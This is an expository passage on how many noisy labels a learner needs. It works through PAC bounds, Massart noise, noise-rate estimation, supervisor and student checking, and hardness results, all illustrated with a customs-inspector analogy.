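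When 25 percent of the labels are wrong, a single "smuggler" label carries almost no information. Among 100,000 travelers, about 417 arrive in the right window, and about 312 of them are labeled "smuggler", but so are about 24,900 innocent travelers. Only one "smuggler" label in 81 is therefore correct. The average information per label falls from 0.039 bits to 0.0033, a factor of 12, although 1/(1−2η)² is only 4. The factor grows as the window gets shorter, because a noise-free "smuggler" label would carry more information, while a smaller share of the noisy ones would be correct.

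Gentile and Helmbold used a construction like this to strengthen the lower bound for rules that answer yes inside any of several intervals. They divided the line into blocks, with one short interval hidden in each block. When the noise rate stays above some fixed positive level, every learner needs at least order

(d / (ε(1−2η)²)) log(1/ε)

examples. Their bound for correct labels in the same construction is of order d/ε, without the logarithm. The stronger result also holds for several common geometric classes, including rectangles and half-spaces (rules that split the inputs with a flat boundary). For these classes, the learner that knows the distribution and uses a cover can't be improved by more than a constant factor at such noise rates.

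### Choosing whom to search

So far the official has not been able to choose which travelers to search. In the violin problem, most of her labels are wasted on people with other luggage. If she could choose, she would search only violin carriers and need only ε times as many labels. Learning theorists call such chosen searches *membership queries*, a strong form of active learning, in which the learner picks which inputs get labeled.

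An official who chooses which travelers to search can need far fewer searches. Suppose smugglers are exactly the travelers whose bags weigh more than some unknown limit, and the official wants a true error below ε = 0.001. If labels are correct, she can achieve this in nine searches by repeatedly searching someone whose bag has the median weight in the remaining range and discarding the half that the label rules out.

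At η = 0.49, she can follow the same plan but replace each search with a majority vote. To keep the total chance of failure at 5 percent, she needs about 16,000 labels per vote, or 145,000 altogether. With random travelers, she would need at least 3.3 million by the two-rule argument. Choosing the travelers therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of at least 20, though she would need only 9 without noise.

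Some strategies are more efficient than separate votes. Aslam's *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching* (1995) studies how to search for an unknown quantity by asking yes-or-no questions when each answer is independently wrong with a probability below one half. It reduces this problem to one in which the fraction of wrong answers never exceeds a fixed limit, and gives efficient algorithms for it.

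But no strategy can beat the limit on bits per label. Gentile and Helmbold proved that a learner that chooses its own inputs needs at least

((1−δ) log₂(N−1) − 1) / (1−H(η))

labels. Here N is the number of rules in the class that are far enough apart that no single rule is within ε of two of them. The bound holds even if the learner bases each choice on all the earlier labels, and they remark that it extends to arbitrary yes-or-no questions. For the bags, there are 501 such rules, so the official needs at least 7.5 bits and therefore 26,000 labels.

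Choosing which examples to label saves less in other classes. With the 20 kinds of luggage, the official can ignore the 80 percent of travelers with ordinary luggage, which cuts the number of labels she needs from 114,000 to about 23,000. She still needs over a thousand for each kind. Gentile and Helmbold's bound implies that every class requires at least on the order of d/(1−2η)² labels. In the search for the six-minute window, choosing examples hardly helps even when the labels are correct, because a label of "innocent" rules out only one of the 240 windows.

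These calculations also assume that each label is wrong or right independently of the others. If the official searches one bag repeatedly and the inspector makes the same mistake each time, the repeated searches give no new information.

### Sharing labels between airports

Sharing labels across related problems might also reduce the number needed. Suppose k airports have different mixes of travelers, but the same rule identifies smugglers at all of them. With correct labels, learning a good rule for every airport takes only on the order of (d+k)/ε examples in total, up to logarithmic factors. When d is much larger than k, this is hardly more than one airport would need alone.

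Hanashiro and colleagues showed that noise largely destroys this saving. At a noise rate of one quarter, the total is at least of order

d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

The problem is that a rule learned from the pooled data may work at some airports and fail at others, so the official has to check it at each one. With correct labels, she can do this by looking for a few disagreements between the rule and the labels. With noisy labels, even the correct rule disagrees with a quarter of them, so she has to distinguish a disagreement rate of 25 percent from one slightly higher. That takes order 1/ε² labels at each airport. Learning from scratch at each airport instead takes order d/ε labels.

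For instance, if d = 50, k = 10 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the total with correct labels would be 6,000 examples. With noisy labels, the formula gives 55,000, about the same as learning separately at all ten airports.

### Quantum examples

Arunachalam and de Wolf asked whether a learner could learn from fewer examples if the examples were quantum. A *quantum example* is a quantum state that combines all possible inputs, each paired with its label. Each input x has amplitude √D(x), where D(x) is the probability of x. Measuring the state produces one ordinary random example, so a quantum learner never needs more examples than an ordinary one.

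A quantum learner sometimes needs far fewer examples than an ordinary one. Suppose a rule answers yes when a traveler shows an odd number of the traits on a secret list, and every combination of n traits is equally common. An ordinary learner needs about n examples to identify the list, while a quantum learner needs a constant number, however large n is. But Arunachalam and de Wolf proved that when a learner must succeed under every distribution, quantum examples reduce the number needed by at most a constant factor.

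They extended the result to labels flipped at random. In a noisy quantum example, the correct label for input x has amplitude √((1−η)D(x)) and the wrong label has amplitude √(ηD(x)). Every quantum learner still needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/(ε(1−2η)²) such examples, which matches the best bound they knew for ordinary examples.

The violin problem shows why. The *overlap* of two quantum states limits how well any measurement can distinguish them. It is 1 for identical states and 0 for perfectly distinguishable ones. The quantum examples for the two rules differ only in the part for violin carriers, where their overlap is q = 2√(η(1−η)), the same q as in the Chernoff bound. At η = 0.49, q is 0.9998. The overlap of the full examples is 1−ε(1−q), so with m examples it is (1−ε(1−q))ᵐ.

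With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.49, a learner needs about 41,500 quantum examples according to the standard formula for distinguishing two quantum states, compared with about 68,000 ordinary examples. The reduction approaches a factor of two as δ shrinks.

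## How does error fall as noisy labels accumulate?

The official often has to work with the labels the airport has already collected, rather than choosing a tolerance and ordering enough searches to meet it. She wants to know how good a rule she can learn from them. When labels are barely better than chance, the rule's true error improves little until she has many of them, then falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labels.

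Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, derived how fast error falls under disagreement minimization when the class has VC dimension d and contains the correct rule. They assume that every label is right with probability at least (1+h)/2, so the flip probability can vary between examples but never exceeds (1−h)/2. Diochnos calls this model Massart noise. Random classification noise is the special case in which every label has the same flip probability η. If η = (1−h)/2, then h is the advantage, 1−2η. For labels that are 51 percent accurate, h = 0.02.

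### Two rates and a threshold

Massart and Nédélec measure excess noisy error, averaged over samples. In the worst case, it is of order

- √(d/m) when m is below d/h²
- d/(mh) when m is above d/h², up to a logarithmic factor.

Both expressions equal h when m = d/h². Massart and Nédélec also proved that no learner can beat the smaller of the two by more than a constant factor.

The slower rate, √(d/m), arises because a wrong rule can fit the sample better than the correct one by luck. In a version of the luggage problem with 100 equally common kinds and no ordinary luggage, d = 100, and 10,000 travelers give the official about 100 labels for each kind. If labels are 51 percent accurate, the correct rule matches about 51 of every 100. To minimize disagreements, the official sides with the majority for each kind, which contains about 54 of the 100 labels on average. Her rule therefore fits the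 sample better than the correct rule does, but it is right for only about 58 percent of the kinds.

If the labels were pure coin tosses, the majority's share would still exceed one half by about 0.4√(d/m). With the actual labels, the correct answer's expected share exceeds one half by h/2. These two excesses are about the same size when m is of order d/h².

Beyond that point, luck matters less because the remaining competitors are similar to the correct rule. Consider a rule with excess noisy error x. Each kind of traveler that it gets wrong adds at least h times that kind's frequency to x, so the rule is wrong about at most a fraction x/h of travelers. Only their labels affect the comparison with the correct rule. This reduces the typical effect of luck from √(d/m) to about √(d/m) · √(x/h). The rule can win only if luck makes up for its excess error, which requires

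x ≤ √(dx/(mh)), or x ≤ d/(mh).

The fraction x/h is never more than 1, so this argument improves on √(d/m) only once x is below h, which happens when m exceeds d/h².

### What happens to the true error

Under random classification noise, dividing the excess noisy error by h gives the true error. Above the threshold, the true error is of order d/(mh²). Below the threshold, the division gives a bound of √(d/m)/h, which is more than 1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing.

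With d = 100 and h = 0.02, the threshold is 250,000 labels. The formula gives a true error of 0.1 at 2.5 million labels, ten times the threshold. These figures leave out constants and the logarithm. The last column of the next table gives a more precise true error for the luggage problem, calculated with a normal approximation and the frequencies of luggage that are hardest for the official.

| Labels m | Smaller of √(d/m) and d/(mh) | Divided by h | True error, 100 kinds of luggage |
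|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 42% |
| 25,000 | 0.063 | 3.2 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 1.6 | 26% |
| 250,000 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0050 | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| 2,500,000 | 0.0020 | 0.10 | 1.7% |
| 25,000,000 | 0.00020 | 0.010 | 0.17% |

Up to about 355,000 labels, the hardest case is when all 100 kinds are equally common. With more labels, in the hardest case each kind is rare enough to get only about 3,500 labels, and everyone else has ordinary luggage and is innocent. The true error is then about 0.166 d/(mh²), so the official needs roughly 414,000 labels to reach 10 percent.

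The threshold is only a rough scale. The official is right about 62 percent of travelers at a tenth of the threshold and about 98 percent at ten times the threshold. The constant could differ for other classes. Massart and Nédélec's general lower bound has a constant of about 1/54, and the constant in their upper bound is unspecified.

Well above the threshold, doubling the number of labels halves the true error, just as it does with correct labels. For the luggage problem, the constants are also similar. The same calculation with correct labels gives a true error of about 0.184 d/m. So m labels with a small advantage h are worth about mh² correct ones. For example, a million labels that are 51 percent accurate are worth only about 400 correct labels.

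The inverse-square law also holds for some classes with infinite VC dimension, provided the distribution of inputs is fixed. Examples include certain sets of regions with smooth boundaries. For these classes, the logarithm of the number of rules needed to approximate every rule to within ε grows like 1/ε^r, where r is between 0 and 1. Massart and Nédélec's bounds for excess noisy error, divided by h, give a true error of order

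(mh²)^(−1/(1+r))

once mh² is above 1. Halving the true error now takes 2^(1+r) times as many labels instead of twice as many. But m still appears only in the product mh², so reaching any given true error still takes 25 times as many labels at 51 percent accuracy as at 55 percent.

### The logarithmic factor

For a general class of VC dimension d, Massart and Nédélec's upper bound above the threshold is of order

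(d/(mh)) · (1 + ln(mh²/d)).

The logarithmic factor is 1 at the threshold, 3.3 at ten times the threshold and 5.6 at a hundred times. If a class has this factor, reaching a true error of 0.1 takes about 49 times the threshold instead of 10 times, again ignoring constants. In the example with d = 100 and h = 0.02, the number of labels needed rises from 2.5 million to about 12 million.

The luggage problem doesn't have the logarithmic factor, but half-spaces in two or more dimensions do. Massart and Nédélec proved a lower bound for them with the same logarithm multiplied by 1−h, which is 0.98 when labels are 51 percent accurate. Their proof uses a large set of points arranged so that a half-space can separate any small group from the rest. The official then has to find a few smugglers among many innocent travelers, as she did when they all arrived in one six-minute window.

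Hanneke (2016), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, showed that when the noise level is held constant, the error after m labels falls as ln(m)/m if the class of rules has an infinite *star number*, and as 1/m if the star number is finite. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains one rule and, for each input, another rule that differs from the first on that input and no other in the set.

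For rules of the form "stop anyone whose bag weighs more than some limit", the star number is 2, because a small change in the limit can affect only the bag just above it or the bag just below. Intervals have an infinite star number because, however many points there are, replacing the empty interval with a tiny interval around any one point changes the answer for that point alone.

The logarithm also depends on m only through mh²/d, so at any noise level, reaching a given true error takes the same multiple of d/h² examples. When the target error is ε, the logarithm is roughly ln(1/ε), as in Gentile and Helmbold's lower bound.

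Later work has mostly refined the logarithm in this bound. In *Localization of VC Classes*, Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016) replaced it with a more precise measure of the class and kept the basic rate of d/(mh). Their measure can add a term of order d ln(1/h)/(mh), which is about 3.9 times d/(mh) at h = 0.02. They acknowledge that their bound is weaker than earlier ones near the threshold. For example, their bound for the bag-weight rules is of order ln(1/h)/(mh), while an earlier bound by Giné and Koltchinskii gives 1/(mh). The refinement is more useful when labels are well above chance.

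### Are the hardest cases random flips?

Above the threshold, Massart and Nédélec's lower bounds apply even when every label has the same noise rate, although their setting allows some labels to be more reliable than others. The general lower bound uses d−1 rare inputs whose labels have advantage h, and one common input whose label is always right. Each rare input receives about 2/(9h²) labels on average. At h = 0.02, this is 556 labels, and their majority vote is wrong about 32 percent of the time.

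Adding noise to the common input's labels wouldn't make the problem easier. The official already knows the correct answer for that input, and if noisy labels helped, she could flip some of the correct labels herself. The bound therefore also holds for random classification noise, where every input has the same flip probability. Massart and Nédélec's lower bound with the logarithm already uses this kind of noise.

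Below the threshold, the hard case has less noise than h allows. With d = 100 and 10,000 labels, the rare inputs have an advantage of about 0.1, so their labels are 55 percent accurate, which satisfies the assumption that labels are at least 51 percent accurate. The higher accuracy also increases the excess noisy error, because a wrong rule disagrees with labels more often when they are more accurate.

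If all labels are exactly 51 percent accurate, even a rule that is wrong about everyone has an excess noisy error of only 0.02. The √(d/m) rate therefore can't describe random classification noise far below the threshold. Hanneke gives a lower bound of order d/(mh) or h, whichever is smaller. Dividing by h converts this to a bound on true error, which is constant when h is the smaller term. This fits the slow improvement in the first few rows of the table.

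### One power of the advantage or two?

Hanashiro and colleagues' formula is not the only one with a single power of the advantage. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, state that learning half-spaces takes on the order of

d / ((1−2η)ε)

examples when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. (Here d is the number of dimensions, which is one less than the VC dimension.) They derive this from Massart and Nédélec's results. Their ε is again the excess noisy error, because they ask for a rule that disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε of the *noisy* labels. In the lower bound by Arunachalam and de Wolf, which has two powers, ε is the true error.

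Suppose the official wants a true error of 0.1 when d = 100 and h = 0.02. The corresponding excess noisy error is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Ignoring constants, the formula with one power of h gives 100/(0.02 × 0.002) = 2.5 million labels. The formula with two powers of h gives the same number, 100/(0.02² × 0.1) = 2.5 million.

If she forgot to convert and put 0.1 into the formula with one power, she would calculate that she needs only 50,000 labels. That many labels would meet the target, but the target would be useless because it allows a rule to disagree with 59 percent of the noisy labels, and even a rule that is wrong about every traveler disagrees with only 51 percent.

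The formulas also give different answers about how much more data worse labels require, because they hold different things constant:

| Target | Labels at 55% accuracy | Labels at 51% accuracy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess noisy error of 0.002 | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 5 times |
| True error of 0.1 | 100,000 | 2,500,000 | 25 times |

The target in the first row allows more true error as the labels get worse. An excess error of 0.002 on the noisy labels means a true error of 2 percent when labels are 55 percent accurate, but 10 percent when they are 51 percent accurate. If the target is instead a fixed true error, measured against correct labels, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between label accuracy and 50 percent.

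### When nothing is known about the noise

*Agnostic* learning makes no assumptions about how the labels arise. The learner only tries to match the noisy labels almost as well as the best rule in the class does. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits techniques that Talagrand published in 1994 with showing that disagreement minimization is optimal here, without an extra logarithm. In the worst case, the excess noisy error is of order √(d/m) however large m is. Reaching an excess noisy error of h times ε therefore takes on the order of

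d / (ε²h²)

labels. An official who relied on this bound would pay the same price for noise, but she would need 1/ε times as many labels as under random classification noise. In the example with a target true error of 0.1, that means 25 million instead of 2.5 million.

The agnostic bound is looser because it must hold for the worst possible noise at every sample size. With d = 100 and 25 million labels, the worst case includes labels that are only 50.1 percent accurate, and with those the excess noisy error is still of order 0.002. If the official knows that every label is at least 51 percent accurate, she can rule out such labels, and the bound falls to 0.0002.

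Knowing the *average* accuracy of the labels is not enough to get the faster rate. An earlier bound by Devroye and Lugosi uses only the average noise rate. If 25 percent of the labels are wrong, d = 100 and m = 40,000, it gives an excess noisy error of about 0.025, ignoring constants and logarithms. Massart and Nédélec's bound gives 0.005 if no traveler's label has more than a 25 percent chance of being wrong. The average allows some labels to be almost coin tosses if others are more reliable, and Massart and Nédélec point out that the hardest cases for the earlier bound are like this.

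A condition introduced by Mammen and Tsybakov covers situations in between, where some labels are close to coin tosses but not too many. It requires that a rule that is wrong about a fraction e of travelers has an excess noisy error of at least (he)^θ, for some θ of at least 1. Above a corresponding threshold, Massart and Nédélec's bound on the excess noisy error is then of order

(d/(mh))^(θ/(2θ−1)),

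up to a logarithm. Random classification noise satisfies the condition with θ = 1, which gives the fast rate. As θ grows, the exponent approaches the one half of agnostic learning. At θ = 2, for instance, halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many labels, compared with twice as many under random flips and four times as many with no assumption about the noise.

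## What if the noise rate is unknown?

Disagreement minimization picks the same rule whatever the noise rate is, but the official needs an upper bound η_b on it to know when she has enough labels. Angluin and Laird showed that she can get this bound from the noisy labels if she knows that the labels are right more often than wrong.

On average, the correct rule disagrees with the labels at the noise rate η, and no rule disagrees less, so the lowest disagreement rate measured in the class is an estimate of η. It is hard to decide how precise this estimate must be, because a useful upper bound on η must lie between η and one half, and the official doesn't know how wide that gap is. If her lowest measured rate is 0.49 and it could be off by 0.02, the labels might be no better than coin tosses.

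### Guessing a bound and testing it

Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a guess of 1/4 and halves the distance to one half in each round, so the next guesses are 3/8 and 7/16. In round r, the guess is 1/2 − 1/2^(r+1). The official collects a fresh sample large enough to measure every rule's disagreement rate to within a margin of 1/2^(r+2). If the lowest measured rate is below the guess by more than this margin, she stops and uses the guess as η_b. Otherwise, she goes to the next round.

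Diochnos uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that 2^(2r+3) ln(2^(r+1)N/δ) labels are enough for round r. The official can't know in advance how many rounds there will be, so she allows a failure probability of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, which keeps the total at or below δ. The next table gives the sample sizes for a million rules (N = 2^20) and δ = 0.05.

| Round | Guess | Stop if the lowest rate is below | New labels |
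|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.1250 | 584 |
| 2 | 0.3750 | 0.3125 | 2,425 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.4063 | 10,052 |
| 4 | 0.4688 | 0.4531 | 41,625 |
| 5 | 0.4844 | 0.4766 | 172,176 |
| 6 | 0.4922 | 0.4883 | 711,417 |
| 7 | 0.4961 | 0.4941 | 2,936,518 |

Suppose the true noise rate is 0.49. The guess in round 6 is already a valid bound, but the lowest measured rate will be about 0.49, too close to the guess for the official to be sure. She usually stops in round 7, after 3.9 million labels.

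If every measured disagreement rate is within the margin of its expected value, she can't stop while the guess is below η. Every rule's expected rate is above such a guess, so no measured rate can be more than the margin below the guess. She must stop once the guess exceeds η by at least two margins, because the correct rule's measured rate is at most η plus the margin. This happens once 1/2^r is at most (1−2η)/2, so she stops by round 1 + log₂(1/(1−2η)), rounded up.

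Each sample is slightly more than four times as large as the one before, so the last round accounts for about three quarters of the total. In that round, 2^r is at most 4/(1−2η). The total is therefore of order

ln(N/((1−2η)δ)) / (1−2η)²

The number of labels needed to find a bound on the noise rate depends on the advantage in the same way as the number needed to learn the rule, but it doesn't depend on the tolerance ε. At η = 0.49 and ε = 0.1, finding the bound takes more labels than the 843,000 that would be enough to learn the rule if the official knew η. At the same noise rate and ε = 0.001, learning takes 84 million labels, and finding the bound adds little to the total.

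A loose bound also increases the number of labels the official needs. With η_b = 0.4961 in place of 0.49, the Chernoff formula for ε = 0.1 gives 5.5 million labels instead of 843,000. Diochnos proved that η_b's distance from one half is at least a quarter of the true rate's distance, so the increase is never more than about sixteenfold. She can reduce the number of labels by adding the margin to the lowest rate she measured in the last round, which gives a bound of about 0.492 and a total of 1.3 million.

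If the labels are coin tosses, every guess is below the noise rate, and with probability at least 1−δ the procedure never stops. The official can confirm that the labels contain some information but never that they contain none, because the procedure might stop in the next round.

### When the estimate goes wrong

The procedure assumes that the class contains the correct rule. Otherwise the lowest disagreement rate combines the noise with the error of the best rule in the class. A lowest rate of 30 percent could mean a noise rate of 30 percent and a perfect rule, or a noise rate of 25 percent and a best rule that is wrong for 10 percent of travelers. The bound still holds, because no rule's expected disagreement rate is below η, but it can be much too high.

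The bound can be too low if some travelers are harder to label than others. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of input, which can be adapted to customs. Suppose everyone is a smuggler and one traveler in ten carries a violin case. The inspector mislabels about 60 percent of the travelers with violin cases and about 48 percent of the rest. The average noise rate is 49.2 percent, but the rule "stop everyone without a violin case" disagrees with only 47.2 percent of the labels. If the class contains this rule, the official will usually stop in round 5 with a bound of 48.4 percent and let the violin carriers through.

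The flip rate may also differ between smugglers and innocent travelers. Bakshi and Maity (2023) studied this case in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, without assuming that a traveler's attributes determine the answer. Some violin carriers may be smugglers and others innocent, so the best rule stops each kind of traveler that is more likely than not to be smuggling. They proved that even unlimited noisy labels aren't enough to find this rule, unless there are only two possible answers and both are equally common.

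For example, suppose the official knows that 30 percent of travelers are smugglers, and the inspector labels 40 percent as smugglers. The inspector might be flipping a quarter of all labels, or he might catch every smuggler and wrongly accuse one innocent traveler in seven. If he labels 54 percent of violin carriers as smugglers, the first explanation implies that 58 percent of them are, and the second implies 46 percent. Both explanations fit the noisy labels, but the official should stop violin carriers only if the first is true.

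If exactly half of all travelers are smugglers, the flip rates don't matter, because a kind of traveler is more likely than not to be smuggling whenever its share of "smuggler" labels is above the overall share. The two-way questions that Burns and colleagues used are roughly balanced like this, but Bakshi and Maity point out that someone who sees only noisy labels can't verify the balance.

Knowledge about particular inputs can also help estimate the noise rate. If the official knows that flight crews never smuggle, the share of crew members whom the inspector labels as smugglers is the flip rate for innocent travelers. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) derives upper bounds on both flip rates from noisy data and shows that, under a mild assumption about the correct labels, these bounds can be used as estimates.

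### A rule and its opposite

Some classes, such as half-spaces and neural networks, contain the opposite of every rule in them. For neural networks, this is because swapping a network's two outputs gives another network. With these classes, a learner can't tell from noisy labels alone whether the noise rate is 49 or 51 percent, because labels that disagree with one rule 51 percent of the time disagree with its opposite 49 percent of the time.

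For example, if everyone except violin carriers is a smuggler and 51 percent of labels are wrong, disagreement minimization will choose the rule "stop only violin carriers", which is wrong about everyone, and more data won't help.

Other ways of estimating the noise rate have the same limitation. *Statistical Active Learning Algorithms for Noise Tolerance and Differential Privacy* (2013) estimates η for half-spaces by measuring how often randomly chosen half-spaces agree with the labels, so it doesn't need to search for the best one. It assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the boundary passes through its center. In two dimensions, a random half-space's rate of agreement with correct labels differs from 50 percent by an average of 25 percentage points. If the average difference is only half a point with noisy labels, the advantage must be 0.02 in size, but labels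 that are right 49 percent of the time would give the same average as labels that are right 51 percent of the time.

Adding more labelers doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reviews proofs that the joint answers of three labelers determine how accurate each one is, when their errors are independent given the correct answer. Two labelers with advantages h₁ and h₂ agree with probability (1 + h₁h₂)/2, so the three pairwise agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown advantages. But reversing the sign of all three advantages leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so three labelers who are each right 49 percent of the time agree as often as three who are each right 51 percent of the time. The method also needs many questions when accuracy is near chance. Two labelers with 51 percent accuracy agree on 50.02 percent of questions, and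 distinguishing that from 50 percent takes about 39 million questions at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power.

Classes without opposites can have nearly the same problem. A list of required traits can't express "stop everyone except violin carriers", but the empty list stops everyone, which is almost the same rule if violins are rare. If one traveler in a thousand carries a violin, the official needs about 6.8 million labels to tell with 95 percent confidence whether the rule is "stop violin carriers" with 49 percent noise or "stop everyone" with 51 percent noise.

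Simple outside information can be enough to choose between a rule and its opposite. For example, an official who knows that most travelers are innocent can reject any rule that stops most of them. This doesn't work for balanced questions, where a rule and its opposite answer yes equally often.

### Checking the supervisor against correct answers

The official could instead search some travelers thoroughly and count how often the inspector was right. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of searches. To distinguish an accuracy of p₁ from a lower one, p₀, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power needs

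((1.645√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁−p₀))²

items. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.51, this is about 15,500 correctly labeled travelers. The inspector passes if he is right about at least 50.7 percent of them. A coin would pass one time in twenty, and an inspector who really is 51 percent accurate would fail one time in five. At 55 percent accuracy, the formula gives only about 620 travelers.

An official with 15,500 correct labels may not need the inspector. If she tracks twenty traits and trains directly on those labels, she can be 95 percent confident that the learned rule's true error is below about 0.1 percent. If she accepts a true error of up to 10 percent, she needs only 169 correct labels, so certifying the inspector takes about 90 times as many correct labels as training without him.

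Certification makes more sense for very large classes, because the number of labels it needs doesn't depend on the size of the class. With a VC dimension of 100,000 and ε = 0.1, learning from correct labels takes on the order of a million labels, while certification takes 15,500.

### Checking the student instead

Training the student first and then checking it takes far fewer correct labels. Suppose there are enough weak labels for disagreement minimization to find either a rule that is right 90 percent of the time or the opposite of such a rule. The official can test the result on three correctly labeled travelers, keeping it if it gets most of them right and reversing it otherwise. She will choose the right direction 97 percent of the time, or 99 percent with five travelers.

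Eight correct labels are enough to test whether the student has learned anything. A student that answers at random gets at least seven of eight right only 3.5 percent of the time, while a student with 90 percent accuracy does so 81 percent of the time. This test is slightly more reliable than the one that needed 15,500 labels for the supervisor. The student is easier to check because it has already combined the small advantages of a very large number of weak labels.

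A failed test is harder to interpret, because the supervisor may be guessing or there may have been too few weak labels. A less accurate student also takes more correct labels to check. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, choosing between it and its opposite with 95 percent confidence takes about 65 correct labels.

Measuring the student's accuracy precisely takes even more correct labels, and the supervisor's labels can't replace many of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of correct labels needed.

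### Choosing between students on noisy labels

Developers usually train several students with different settings and keep the one that does best on examples set aside from training. If the labels on those examples are also weak, choosing the best student can take more labels than certifying the supervisor.

Suppose two students give different answers on 5 percent of inputs, and one of them is always right there. The better student is 5 percentage points more accurate, but at η = 0.49 matches only 0.1 percentage points more of the noisy labels. Labels for the other 95 percent of inputs don't affect the comparison. On the inputs where the students differ, the label matches the better student 51 percent of the time, so the official again has to distinguish 51 percent from 50. By the same test, she needs about 15,500 labels on those inputs, or roughly 310,000 in total. If she picks the student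 with more matches and accepts a 5 percent chance of choosing wrongly, about 135,000 labels in total are enough. With correct labels, 59 would be enough, because she only has to see one input where the students differ.

The test needs many more labels when neither student is always right. If the better student is right on 60 percent of the inputs where the two differ, the labels match its answers on only 50.2 percent of those inputs, and the test needs 7.7 million labels.

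The official needs fewer labels if he or she runs both students on unlabeled inputs and labels only those on which they differ. In the first example, this reduces the number of weak labels from 310,000 to 15,500. A single correct label on one of those inputs would also be enough.

The official might also consider buying several labels for each input and taking a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per input is better when the budget is large and unlabeled inputs are cheap. Near chance, a vote of three multiplies the advantage by 1.5 but lets her label only a third as many inputs, so she would need about a third more labels in total. Dorner and Hardt also compared the two approaches numerically for nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, gap and budget, and single labels always did better.

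Their theorem requires the labels to be at least as accurate where the better student is right as where the worse student is right. This can fail when a student has learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the better student alone is right on 3 percent of inputs, where 51 percent of labels are correct, and the worse student alone is right on 2 percent, where 60 percent are correct. The worse student matches 0.34 percentage points more of the labels on average, so collecting more labels makes the official more likely to choose the worse student.

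In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu, Shen and colleagues tested model selection on eight English-language datasets, with weak labels from sources such as heuristic rules. Every method they tried produced models more accurate than the weak labels when they chose training settings using correct held-out labels. With weak held-out labels, the models barely improved on the weak labels and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings. Errors from heuristic rules are systematic, so a larger set of weak held-out labels might not have helped.

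Using about 30 correct labels per class for model selection gave most of the benefit on the classification tasks. But Zhu and colleagues found that on most datasets, training directly on the correct labels was better once there were more than about ten per class. Even with five per class, training on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones did almost as well as the more sophisticated methods.

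## Can the learning be done in reasonable time?

Checking every rule to find the one that disagrees with the fewest labels soon takes too long, since 100 traits allow about 10^30 lists. Many classes of rules have much faster methods. These need more labels, but the number needed still grows with the inverse square of the labels' advantage over chance. For a few classes, nobody knows a fast method that works when the labels are barely better than chance.

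### Why disagreements are hard to minimize

Angluin and Laird proved that minimizing disagreements is hard even for lists of traits, because anyone who could do it quickly could also quickly solve the *vertex cover* problem. An example of that problem is placing cameras at as few of a city's junctions as possible so that every street has a camera on at least one end.

The proof converts the city map into a sample of travelers, with one trait for each of the n junctions. For each junction, the sample contains one traveler labeled "smuggler" who shows every trait except that junction's. For each street, it contains n+1 identical travelers labeled "innocent" who show every trait except the two for the junctions at the street's ends.

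The official's rule stops anyone who shows every trait on her list. Each trait she adds creates one disagreement, because the rule then lets through one traveler labeled "smuggler". But if she lists neither trait for some street, the rule stops n+1 travelers labeled "innocent", which creates more disagreements than listing every trait would. The list with the fewest disagreements therefore gives the smallest set of junctions that covers every street.

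Vertex cover is *NP-complete*. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of these problems would lead to polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

This doesn't mean that learning a list from noisy labels is hard. The travelers in the proof are contrived, and the official needs only a list with a small true error, not the one with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird stress that their result applies only to the direct approach, and they give a faster one.

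### Testing one trait at a time

Suppose the official wants to know whether "nervous" belongs on the list. If it does, every calm traveler is innocent, so the share of calm travelers labeled "smuggler" is the noise rate, η. If it doesn't, some calm travelers may be smugglers. If a fraction r of them are, the share rises to η + (1−2η)r, just as a rule's disagreement rate rises with its true error.

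The official can therefore test each trait separately and drop those with too high a share. With 100 traits, this takes 100 tests instead of 10^30. If almost every traveler shows a particular trait, the official won't have enough data to test it, but it hardly matters whether that trait is on the list.

She needs an estimate of η to run the tests. The lowest share among the traits she can test usually works, because any trait on the correct list has a share of η. If none of the traits she can test is on the correct list, almost everyone must be a smuggler, so the overall share of "innocent" labels is close to η. Angluin and Laird use the smaller of the two estimates.

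They designed the method for a broader class called *k-CNF formulas*, which are lists of conditions that each offer up to k alternatives, such as "nervous, or carrying a violin, or not wearing a hat". With n traits there are at most (2n+1)^k conditions. For n = 20 and k = 3, that is 68,921 conditions to test, a tiny fraction of the number of ways to combine them. The final formula may disagree with more labels than the best one, but its true error is below ε with probability at least 1−δ. The running time is polynomial in 1/(1−2η_b), as their definition of efficiency requires.

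### Learning from averages

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) turned this idea into a general method. Its learner uses only *statistical queries* and never sees individual examples. Each query returns the average of some function of the labeled examples, such as the fraction of travelers who are calm smugglers, to within a tolerance α that the learner chooses. Kearns proved that any efficient learner of this kind can be made to work with random classification noise, because the noise changes each average in a predictable way that the official can reverse.

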